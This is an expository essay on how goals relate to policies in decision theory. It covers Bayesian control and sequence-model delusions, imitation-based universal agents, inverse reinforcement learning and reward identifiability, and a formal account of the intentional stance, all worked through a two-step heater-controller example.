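Boundedness is a strong assumption if taken literally, although Ortega and Braun call these assumptions mild. In the two-lever problem, each pull adds 0.83 to the evidence on average (in natural logarithms), with a standard deviation of 1.11. The total typically differs from its average by about 11 after 100 pulls and 111 after 10,000, so no fixed bound holds. The weights still converge, because the average total grows faster, from 83 to about 8,300. This example shows that boundedness is not necessary for convergence, although the conditions together are sufficient. Ortega and Braun leave infinite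 lists of experts to future work, although both of their test problems use a continuous range of experts.

### Delusions in sequence models

The naive mistake is easy to make with a sequence model, which learns from records to predict the next symbol from the ones before it. Large language models are sequence models, and their success prompted *Shaking the foundations* (2021), in which Ortega and co-authors study what happens when people use such models to choose actions.

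Suppose we train a sequence model on records of people who knew which lever was good and pulled it nine times out of ten. After "left, no payout" the model should predict another left pull with probability 0.65, which is correct for those records. If we then let the model play, we add each action it generates to the record, and it predicts the next symbol as if an informed person had made the pull. It is now the naive agent in the table above, even though its training contained no error.

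*Shaking the foundations* calls this a delusion. The agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. The cause is a confounder, a hidden factor that influenced both the actions and the observations in the records. In the lever example, the confounder is which lever was good, since the demonstrators knew it and the payouts depended on it. The remedy is to treat each action the model generates as an intervention, which requires a causal model. The paper shows that a model can learn to do this if its predictions of observations are trained on what actually happened, and its predictions of actions on a counterfactual signal, meaning what an expert would have done at that point.

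Conditioning on one's own actions does no harm when there is no hidden confounder. If the demonstrators had known only what the record contains, their pulls would add no information about the levers. *Shaking the foundations* concludes that self-delusion may not significantly affect many practical domains. The distinction matters to the extent that the demonstrators knew things the record leaves out.

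### Purpose as imitation

In the control rule, the designer supplies the experts and so decides what each one is for. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, tries to avoid this step. He starts from Solomonoff's method of prediction, which mixes all computable hypotheses and gives shorter programs more weight, for instance 2^−n for a program of n bits. He applies it to joint histories, so each program generates both actions and observations. As in the control rule, observations update the weights but the agent's own actions do not.

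An agent that considers all programs can learn to predict its environment perfectly and still have no basis for acting. The designer's experts paired each set of predictions with one suitable policy, so learning about the environment also determined what to do. Among all programs, each set of predictions is paired with every computable policy. Observations never change the relative weight of two programs that make the same predictions, even if one would pull left and the other right.

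Ortega's answer is to let the environment sometimes show the agent what comes next. In his main example, the environment presents a series of prompts, and a coin toss after each one decides whether the environment or the agent responds. A response from the environment is an observation, so it counts as evidence. When the agent responds, Ortega compares its response with the counterfactual action, which is the response the environment would have given at that point.

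He proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's responses and these counterfactual ones is finite. On the prompts that the environment answers, the mixture's total expected loss relative to the true program is at most −ln w, where w is that program's prior weight. The coin flip doesn't depend on what the response will be, so given the history so far, the prompts the agent answers are no harder on average than the others. The same bound therefore applies to the agent's prompts, multiplied by the largest odds of the agent answering at any step.

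For a true program of 100 bits, −ln w is about 69. If the coin is fair and the correct responses are deterministic, the agent's expected number of mistakes is at most about 69, however long the interaction lasts. If the agent has to answer nine prompts in ten, this bound rises to about 624.

The proof relies heavily on the coin toss. If a teacher reveals the answers only to easy questions, the answers the agent sees do not represent the ones it must give. If a light shows whose turn it is, a program can have one rule for the environment's turns and another for the agent's, and the agent gets no evidence about the second. Ortega names both kinds of failure. The guarantee fits ordinary dialogue only loosely, because people in conversation usually know whose turn it is, though Ortega presents turn-taking in dialogue as an instance of his scheme. The mixture is also an idealisation that no computable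 agent can match over the full class of programs.

Ortega uses this construction to propose that purposeful behaviour can come from continuing patterns. A child learns to apologise and a driver learns to merge by adopting what others do and say, without a score that defines success. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, instead combines Solomonoff's prediction with a reward to maximise, and this externally set reward defines the agent's purpose. In Ortega's scheme, a reward is one kind of observation among many, and maximising it is one pattern that an agent may pick up.

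### The case for reward

A defender of reward can reply that an imitating agent continues a pattern whether or not it is worth continuing. The bound measures only how far the agent is from what the environment would have produced. If the demonstrators always pull the worse lever, the agent learns to pull it too, and missing payouts will not change this unless the demonstrators responded to them. A reward ranks outcomes independently of what the demonstrators do, so an agent that maximises it can improve on them. Ortega accepts this limitation and does not claim that his agent achieves optimal reward or is safe.

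Reward also gives an agent a reason to seek information. As a counterexample to their own rule, Ortega and Braun describe an environment that pays only after k consecutive presses of button A, where any press of B sends the agent back to the start. A second environment swaps the buttons. An agent that plans for expected reward presses one button k times and then knows which environment it is in. An agent following the control rule gets no evidence until a reward arrives, so it picks either button with equal probability at every step and needs about 2^k presses to get a long enough run. For k = 20, that is roughly a million presses instead of 20. Keeping the same expert for several steps would help here, but they add that this can fail if the required run grows over time.

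In a milder test, with ten levers, Ortega and Braun compared the control rule with Gittins indices, a method that plans its exploration in advance. The Gittins method earned clearly more at first, but the two performed equally well by the end. Computing the Gittins indices took several hours, while the control rule needed no advance computation.

The computation required is the main practical argument on the other side. Ortega and Braun note in their 2013 paper that the time needed to find an optimal policy grows exponentially with the horizon. They also object that the designer must commit to a complete policy before the agent has interacted at all, and must put a lot of computation into a model that may turn out to be wrong. Both objections concern how to find a good policy, so they do not show that reward is the wrong account of what makes a policy good. The control rule also usually relies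 on reward at an earlier stage, since the obvious way to build an expert is to compute the best policy for its environment under some utility function. Ortega's 2026 scheme removes that dependence by using demonstrations, so whoever produces them chooses the purpose.

The two accounts can also lead to the same behaviour. Ortega shows that his imitator can learn any computable rule for responding to prompts, including one that computes the best plan for a reward stated in the prompt. The imitator makes a finite expected number of mistakes, after which its responses to such prompts match those of an agent built to maximise that reward.

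## How a goal produces a policy, and how different goals produce the same one

A designer who wants an agent to maximise utility starts with a number for every complete history and needs an action for every incomplete one. The standard method works backwards from the end. Ortega sets it out for finite histories, using equations that Richard Bellman published in 1957. The designer supplies a utility U(h) for every complete history and an input model P(o | h a), and computes a future utility F for every history:

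F(h) = U(h) if h is complete,

F(h) = max_a Σ_o P(o | h a) F(h a o) otherwise.

For each action available at h, the designer averages F over the possible next observations. F(h) is the largest of these averages, and the policy takes the action that achieves it. If several actions tie, Ortega takes the first in alphabetical order, so the policy is unique.

### The heater's numbers

Suppose the heater controller earns 1 if the second reading is warm and pays 0.2 each time it heats. Whatever it did first, it holds these beliefs about the second reading:

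| First reading | Second action | Probability of a warm second reading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | heat | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| cold | off | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| warm | heat | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 |
| warm | off | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last column leaves out the cost of the first action, which the second action can't change. The best second action is to heat after a cold reading, which is worth 0.7, and to stay off after a warm one, which is worth 0.85.

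For the first step, the controller gives a warm reading probability 0.55 if it heats and 0.5 if it stays off. The two first actions are then worth

heat: 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5825,

off: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.775.

Early heating raises the chance of a warm first reading by 0.05, and a warm first reading is worth 0.15 more than a cold one. The expected benefit is therefore 0.0075, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for heating. The controller therefore starts with off, heats after a cold reading and stays off after a warm one, as in its original table.

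The recursion also fills in the two rows that follow an opening "heat". Expected utility alone would not determine them, because this controller never uses them.

Maximising utility also never requires an agent to act at random. Ortega notes that an optimal random policy is always an arbitrary mixture of optimal deterministic ones. A controller that heats with probability 0.8 after "off, cold" can be optimal only if heating and staying off have the same value there, in which case any other probability would be equally good.

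Ortega defines the reward for a step as the change in future utility it brings. If the controller stays off and reads cold, its reward is 0.7 − 0.775 = −0.075, and if it reads warm, its reward is +0.075. Over a whole history the rewards add up to the utility minus 0.775, so an agent that maximises total reward behaves just like one that maximises utility. These rewards depend on beliefs as well as on the goal. The best action always has an expected reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one, such as −0.1925 for heating at the start. In practice, designers usually specify rewards directly instead of deriving them from an overall utility.

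### Exchanging beliefs for desires

A second controller gains 1 if the second reading is cold and loses 0.2 each time it uses heat. It believes that heating makes a cold second reading more likely. Its table is the one above with "warm second reading" replaced by "cold second reading" and the numbers unchanged. The values 0.7, 0.4, 0.75 and 0.85 are therefore the same as before, as are the two values for the first action, so this controller has the same policy as the first one and the same expected utility, 0.775.

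It believes the room behaves strangely. After a warm first reading, it expects a cold second one with probability 0.85 even if it leaves the heat off. Anyone who knows how rooms behave would find the first account more plausible, but that judgement comes from knowledge about rooms, not from the policy.

The two accounts also disagree about whether the controller succeeds. In a room that behaves as the first controller expects, the first controller's true expected utility is 0.775. The second controller expects 0.775 as well but gets only

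0.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.025,

because its heating warms the room it wants to cool. Ortega points out that an agent's subjective expected utility equals the true one if the agent knows its environment, and that otherwise we can say little about how they compare.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a human case of the same kind. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that he does have them. The two goals are exact opposites for this hand, but her beliefs about Bob's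 cards are also opposite, so she calls in both cases.

The general reason is visible in the formula for expected utility. Let π(h) be the product of the policy's action probabilities along a complete history h, and let B(h) be the product of the probabilities that the agent gives to the observations. The policy's expected utility is

Σ_h π(h) × B(h) × U(h).

Expected utility depends on beliefs and utility only through the product B(h) × U(h). We can therefore replace B with any beliefs B′ that give every observation a positive probability, and replace U with U′(h) = U(h) × B(h) / B′(h). Every policy keeps the same expected utility, so the ranking of policies does not change.

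For instance, B′ might make each reading a fair coin toss, whatever the controller does. Each pair of readings then has probability 1/4, so U′ is four times the old product. The next table gives the histories that begin with "off, cold".

| Second action and reading | Old belief | Old utility | Product | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat, warm | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| heat, cold | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
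| off, warm | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| off, cold | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "off, cold", heating is worth (1.44 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.7 and staying off is worth (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, as in the original account. This controller heats because of the value it places on histories in which it heated after a cold reading, even though it does not believe that heating warms the room.

Exchanging warm and cold relies on another way the products can change without changing the policy. No action follows the second reading, so π(h) is the same for two histories that differ only in that reading, and only the sum of their products matters. The exchange swaps the two products, which doesn't change their sum.

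This is consistent with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which Ortega uses as the foundation for maximising expected utility. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and the theorem needs preferences over all such assignments, including acts with the same consequence in every state. In Ortega's translation, a state of the world is a deterministic environment and a consequence is a complete history. No policy produces the same history in every environment, because the environment determines the observations. The controller therefore never faces most of the comparisons that Savage's theorem relies on, and even a complete ranking of its policies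 would not separate its beliefs from its utility.

### Inferring a reward when the environment is known

An observer who knows how the room works, and assumes that the controller knows it too, can reject the second controller's beliefs as false. The observer still has to infer which reward the agent maximises from how it behaves in that known environment, a problem researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who doesn't know the environment has to attribute beliefs and a goal together.

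Suppose the observer also assumes that the heater's goal assigns 1 to a warm second reading and subtracts some penalty c for each use of heat. The controller heats after a cold reading, so 0.9 − c must be at least 0.4. It stays off after a warm one, so 0.95 − c must be at most 0.85. Together these put c between 0.1 and 0.5, and off is also the better first action for every c in that range. The observer therefore cannot tell from the policy that the penalty was 0.2, only that it was in this range.

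A wish for a cold second reading no longer fits this form, because it would require two incompatible values for heating. The controller would have to value heating for its own sake at 0.5 or more to heat after a cold reading, but at 0.1 or less to stay off after a warm one.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition for rewards that depend only on the environment's state. In every state, the average value of the next state must be at least as high under the policy's action as under any other action. A state's value is the total reward the policy can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. These values are weighted sums of the rewards, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities. If two reward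 functions satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either.

A reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, because every action is then equally good. Martin gives this case, in lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning, as the reason the problem is ill-posed. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of rewards fits the same policy. They propose heuristics for choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

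Such a rule gives a definite answer, but in the heater example the answer depends on how we measure the margin. If we add up the gaps between the best and second-best actions over all rows of the table, the total is largest at c = 0.5, where heating and staying off tie after a cold reading. If we instead maximize the smallest gap, we get c = 0.3, so neither rule recovers c = 0.2.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. In the heater example, if the observer assumes that the controller always acts optimally, every price strictly between 0.1 and 0.5 leads to the same actions. Within that range, the distribution would therefore stay proportional to the observer's prior, however long the observer watched.

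### Changes to the reward that leave the best policy alone

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies the ways a reward can change without affecting the data an observer gets. Its environments have finitely many observable states and run forever. The reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. The ideas carry over to the heater if each history counts as a state and γ is 1.

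Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, gives an agent extra reward for reaching a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end. For example, we could give the heater a bonus of 0.3 for a warm first reading and deduct 0.3 at the next step without changing any total. Ortega's rewards are also an example of potential shaping. If we start by giving the whole utility as reward at the last step and use the future utility F as the potential for incomplete histories, we get exactly his definition.

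Skalse and colleagues add a second transformation, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. After "off, cold, heat", the heater's utility is 0.8 for a warm reading and −0.2 for a cold one, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If we change these utilities to 0.6 and 1.6, the average is still 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.7. If we also change the utilities after "off, cold, off" to 0.1 for warm and 0.6 for cold, their average stays at 0.4. The controller still heats after a cold reading, though a cold reading now has higher utility than a warm one whichever action it takes. So even when the room's probabilities are known, the controller's behaviour is consistent with a preference for cold, provided the utility may depend on the complete history and not just on the last reading and the amount of heating.

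An optimal policy leaves even more open, because it shows only which actions are best and not by how much. In the definition that Skalse and colleagues give, we may assign any new value Ψ(s) to each state, and then choose any rewards R₂ such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action under the old reward. E is the average over next states. The best actions must just reach the assigned value, and the others may fall short of it by any amount. They prove that an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward up to these changes and no further. Moving the fuel price from 0.2 to 0.4 is one of them.

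Someone who only watches an optimal agent act learns even less, because the agent may never visit some states, and the rewards there can vary widely, within limits, without changing what it does. The heater never starts with "heat", so as far as a watcher can tell, histories that begin that way could have any utilities, as long as the best plan that starts with "heat" is worth no more than 0.775.

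This ambiguity doesn't matter if we only want another controller that acts optimally in the same room, since any reward that passes the test above will do. In a different room, two such rewards can make different actions optimal. Suppose that heating after a cold reading produces a warm one with probability only 0.5, while the effects of staying off are unchanged. Under the original utility, heating is worth 0.3 and staying off 0.4, so staying off is better. Under the redistributed utility, heating is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1 and staying off is still worth 0.4, so heating is better. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution in the old environment can give an action any expected reward in the new one. They note that this requires letting the reward vary with the next state. Data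 from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Three explanations of a random choice

Randomness can make a policy more informative if the observer knows what causes it. Suppose the heater heats with probability 0.8 after "off, cold". A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is a positive number that measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The odds of heating are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value between heating and staying off must equal ln 4, about 1.39. If β is 4.62, heating is worth 0.3 more, which matches the original utility. Skalse and colleagues prove that a noisily rational policy with known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for an agent that maximises expected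 reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

The observer has to get β from somewhere, however. With β at 2.31, the same policy implies a difference of 0.6.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) assume a different kind of noise when they infer goals. Their agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. A probability of 0.8 then means the controller slips one time in five. It doesn't show how much better heating is, because the agent slips equally often whether the alternative is slightly worse or disastrous.

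A third explanation is that the controller might be aiming to heat after 80% of cold readings. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of action-observation sequences. A hungry rat in a maze prefers distributions of paths that are more likely to reach food, so two policies that are equally likely to get it there are equivalent with respect to that goal. Expected utility is one way to rank distributions, but such an ordering can also favour a particular mixture, such as heating after exactly four cold readings in five. A random policy can then be strictly better than every deterministic one, which is impossible under expected utility.

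The wider definition also lets more goals fit a given policy. In a known environment, any policy, random or not, is the best one for an agent that ranks the distribution that policy produces above every other.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Each of these inferences depends on assuming a particular way of getting from a goal to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can still infer without that assumption. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Backward recursion is one planner, and a short-sighted or biased person uses a different one. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. To isolate the problem, they assume that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so further observation would add nothing.

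They show that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since any reward function can be paired with the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. For the heater, their constructions give the following pairs, which all produce the same table.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility | 1 for a warm second reading, minus 0.2 for each use of heat |
| Return the table, whatever the reward | Zero |
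| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that matches the table |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action that matches the table |
| Minimise expected utility | −1 for a warm second reading, plus 0.2 for each use of heat |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate because they merely repackage the policy. The last pair is more troubling because it has real content. For any planner p, they define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Feeding −R into −p cancels the two minus signs, so (−p, −R) produces exactly the same policy as (p, R). For the heater, we replace "max" with "min" in the recursion and change the sign of every utility. The resulting controller prefers cold to warmth and prefers burning fuel to saving it. It has correct beliefs about the room but always picks the worst plan by its own utilities.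 This distinguishes it from the cold-loving controller described earlier, which pursues its goal sensibly but has different beliefs.

A helper who wants to give an agent what it wants must take such pairs into account. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Observing the agent does not rule out any reward function, so it cannot rule out that one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

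### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help identify which goal produced a policy.

Applying the planner to the reward in the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a policy gives that policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns that into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, for example by wrapping the policy in a planner that ignores its input. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. The program for the reversed pair is also at most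 slightly longer than the program for the original, because it needs only two changes of sign.

They then conjecture that for a human, the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, shifts how much that person will pay for something. A reasonable planner has to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between and within cultures, and even one person's judgements change over time. A reasonable pair would thus contain information about whoever is judging, which the policy of the person being judged does not supply.

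The argument depends on the programming language. For any pair, someone could design a language in which that pair has a one-symbol program and all other pairs have very long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where the operations above add only a few symbols. This definition assumes much of the conclusion, but it is hard to reject because a language that could not express a change of sign briefly would be very unusual.

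A "slightly longer" description can still matter. If the prior probability of a pair halves with each additional bit, a pair that is ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as probable. No observation of behaviour could change those odds, since both pairs predict the same actions. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour rational planning, but only if the language gave it a shorter description than its reverse. There is no obvious reason why it would in the heater's case. Adding 1 to the reversed utility, which changes no decision, turns it into "1 for a cold second reading, plus 0.2 for each use of heat". That is as short as the original goal, and "minimise" is as short as "maximise".

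The conjecture about complexity has weaker support, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. It would probably fail for an agent that plans well. The shortest description of a strong chess program's moves may be a search procedure together with the goal of winning. The degenerate pair with a reward of zero is then simple only because its planner contains that search and that goal, so the sensible pair is about as simple. For human beings, much of the complexity comes from requiring a compatible pair to reproduce every action exactly. A rough account of what a person wants could be far shorter, but it would not meet that requirement. Neither point gives a reason to prefer the sensible pair to the reversed pair, which is equally simple.

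Other measures of simplicity do little better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so this measure doesn't rule it out either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but a pair that combines them, using one in some situations and another in the rest, could divide the complexity evenly enough to meet the requirement.

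### Replies that add assumptions about the planner

One could object that the reversed pair is not a rival hypothesis, because wanting a warm room is partly a matter of tending to do what one expects will warm it. On this view, an agent that reliably did the opposite would not want warmth, however we labelled its reward. The objection rules out the reversed pair through a claim about what wanting is, which restricts the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a restriction a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner or the reward that no observation could supply, and they agree that some such assumption is necessary. The assumption about wanting does not rule out the cold-loving controller, which does tend to do what it expects will achieve its goal.

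Most work on inferring rewards assumes noisy rationality, which also excludes the reversed pair, because a noisily rational agent takes better actions more often than worse ones. But people make some mistakes systematically. For example, someone who prefers a warm house might keep forgetting to turn on the heating. If an observer assumes that people choose the option they prefer with probability 0.8, each evening without heating makes the odds that this person prefers the cold four times higher, and ten such evenings make them about a million times higher.

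A more flexible approach is to list particular biases and infer them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that does this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. An observer whose list did not include forgetting would still misjudge the forgetful person's preferences.

Some researchers instead treat apparent mistakes as the result of making the best use of limited time and computing power, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach seems extremely difficult to carry out, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

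They are more hopeful about a method that learns the planner from data. The method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. A sensible planner and its reverse fit the data equally well, so the method settles on the sensible one only if it starts close enough to it.

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observation alone. They propose looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let an observer infer people's wishes and mistakes from their behaviour.

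## Treating any system as if it had a goal

An observer who cannot tell which goal an agent has may still find it useful to describe the agent as having one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the intentional stance. The observer credits a system with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do what would be rational given them. In what Dennett calls the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behavior from its physical make-up instead. An observer taking the physical stance would describe the heater controller as a sensor connected to a switch, while one taking the intentional stance would say that it wants a warm room and expects heating to help.

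McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, express part of this idea mathematically. In their account, an observer can choose whether to describe a system in terms of goals and beliefs, and can describe the same system this way with more than one set of goals and beliefs. Their work belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, in which a system is an as-if agent if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that some formal theory of rationality prescribes for a particular goal and particular beliefs.

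The programme takes no position on whether a true agent needs anything more. Some writers count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others, including Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, hold that such devices at most behave like agents in some ways. McGregor and colleagues argue that even if the sceptics are right, it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent.

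### A goal and an environment in one object

Their main tool is the teleo-environment, an imagined environment with a success signal. At each step it takes the agent's action and returns an observation together with a mark that says whether success occurred at that step. The agent receives the observation but not the mark. Its attributed goal is to make success occur at least once, and any further successes count for nothing. For a policy P, a teleo-environment E and an interaction of T steps, the quantity to maximise is therefore

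S(P, E) = 1 − (probability of no success at any of the T steps).

P is optimal for E if no other policy has a higher S. McGregor and colleagues then call E a permissible attribution, meaning that nothing in P contradicts the claim that the agent believes it is in E and is trying to succeed there. E need not resemble the agent's real surroundings, which their theory leaves out.

McGregor and colleagues let the interaction run forever, but the same ideas work for the heater's two steps. In the earlier example, a warm second reading was worth 1, minus 0.2 for each use of heat. The utilities of complete histories therefore range from −0.4, for heating twice and ending up cold, to 1. Adding 0.4 to each utility and dividing by 1.4 gives numbers between 0 and 1, which we can use as probabilities of success. The teleo-environment produces readings with the probabilities given by the controller's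 beliefs. It never marks a success at step 1, and at step 2 it marks one with the probability assigned to the complete history. For "off, cold, heat, warm" this is (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.4, or about 0.86. The controller's policy succeeds with probability (0.775 + 0.4) / 1.4, or about 0.84, and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

We can convert any utility function over finite histories in this way. McGregor and colleagues leave reward maximisation to future work and expect it to need a somewhat different theory. When success can occur at any step, we multiply the probabilities of failure at each step, whereas we add rewards together. Allowing success only at the last step avoids this difference, but this requires the interaction to end.

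A teleo-environment combines the goal and the beliefs in one object, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually keeps them separate. An observer who tries out a different goal therefore also changes the imagined environment. Combining the two loses little, because a policy's expected utility depends only on the product of beliefs and utility.

### Every policy fits something, and deterministic ones fit exactly

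McGregor and colleagues use the name "doom environment" for a teleo-environment in which success never occurs, whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, as it is when the reward is zero everywhere. Even a system that acts entirely at random is in this sense a perfectly rational agent in a hopeless situation. This attribution is permissible but useless, because it would be equally permissible if the system did anything else.

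A policy passes a stricter test if it is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. Someone who knew the attributed goal and beliefs could then work out exactly what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic.

The proof that every deterministic policy passes uses an environment where success becomes impossible as soon as the agent departs from the policy. The heater controller, for example, starts with off, heats after a cold reading and stays off after a warm one. In its environment, each reading is cold or warm with equal probability, regardless of the action. At each step, success occurs with probability 1/2 if every action so far matches the controller's table. After one action that doesn't match, success never occurs again.

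Suppose that some controller starts with off with probability p, heats after "off, cold" with probability q, and stays off after "off, warm" with probability r. If its first action is off, it succeeds at once half the time. In the other half, it needs the right second action and then another stroke of luck. Its probability of success is

p × [1/2 + 1/2 × (q + r)/2 × 1/2] = p × [1/2 + (q + r)/8].

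This reaches its maximum of 0.75 only when p, q and r are all 1, which is the heater's own policy.

| Controller | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Follows the heater's table | 0.75 |
| Same, but heats after cold only with probability 0.8 | 0.725 |
| Same, but stays off after cold | 0.625 |
| Starts with off, then always takes the wrong action | 0.5 |
| Starts with heat | 0 |

The construction works only if success remains uncertain. If the first "off" guaranteed success, the second action would make no difference, and every controller that starts with "off" would do equally well. Both readings must also be possible, since a controller that never received a warm reading could respond to one in any way. McGregor and colleagues prove that both conditions hold in every teleo-environment that singles out one policy, as long as the agent has at least two actions. The rows that begin with "heat"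 remain unspecified because the heater never uses them.

In the endless version, the agent succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step for as long as it conforms. An agent that always conforms is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of departing before it succeeds, and so of never succeeding.

The other half of the theorem is that a policy that randomises is never the only optimal one. The reason is the same as for expected utility. A controller that heats with probability 0.8 after "off, cold" is an even mixture of one that heats with probability 0.9 there and one that heats with probability 0.7, so its probability of success is the average of theirs. It can be optimal only if all three tie. We can split any randomising policy in the same way, at one history where it randomises.

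A random policy can still be optimal for a more informative environment than the doom environment. If we change the punishing environment to accept either action after "off, cold" and keep it strict everywhere else, the controller that heats there with probability 0.8 is optimal, and controllers that start with heat are not. But a controller that heats there with probability 0.3 is also optimal. A teleo-environment can identify which actions an agent sometimes takes, but not how often it takes each one.

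### Why a fitting goal is no mark of an agent

The theorem shows that optimal behaviour has no special feature by which an observer could recognise agents. McGregor and colleagues call it in a sense a "no-go theorem". A heater with a cut wire, which stays off whatever the reading, is uniquely optimal for an environment in which any use of heat makes success impossible. A stone is also uniquely optimal for some environment, if we describe it as always choosing to stay where it is.

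Determinism is also neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. By the theorem, a teleo-environment can pin down every deterministic policy, including those of the stone and the cut wire. A person who chooses at random between two routes home is still an agent, even though they fail the test.

The result depends on how freely the observer may choose beliefs and goals. In the punishing environment, the heater believes that staying off after a cold reading would ruin everything, although nothing about rooms suggests this. If the observer has to use the room's real probabilities, and a goal of the form "1 for a warm second reading, minus c for each use of heat", far fewer policies fit. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the best policies are these:

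| Price of heating, c | First action | After cold | After warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0025 | heat | heat | heat |
| 0.0025 to 0.1 | off | heat | heat |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | off | heat | off |
| Above 0.5 | off | off | off |

A two-step controller can behave in eight distinct ways, and only these four are optimal for at least one value of c. Heating only when the room is already warm, for example, is never optimal. With such restrictions, the claim that a controller is pursuing warmth at some price is informative because it could be false, whereas every controller can be described as pursuing some goal in some believed environment. The cut wire still qualifies as pursuing warmth, however, because never heating is the best policy when fuel is expensive enough.

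### How attributed beliefs change over time

An observer who attributes beliefs to an agent at the start also needs to know what to attribute after the agent acts and receives an observation. Bayes' rule, the obvious way to update the teleo-environment on that action and observation, can give the wrong result when the goal is to succeed at least once.

McGregor and colleagues give an example with two environments, X and Y. At the first step, the agent succeeds and enters X with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it fails and enters Y. Success after that requires action A in X and action B in Y, but the agent's observations don't show which environment it has entered. Suppose the right action always works.

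| Second action | Chance that this action brings success | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent should choose B. If it is in X, it has already succeeded and nothing it does matters. If it is in Y, only B will help. But an observer who applies Bayes' rule to the observations alone will conclude that the agent now believes it is in X with probability 0.9. An agent that believed this and wanted success from now on would choose A.

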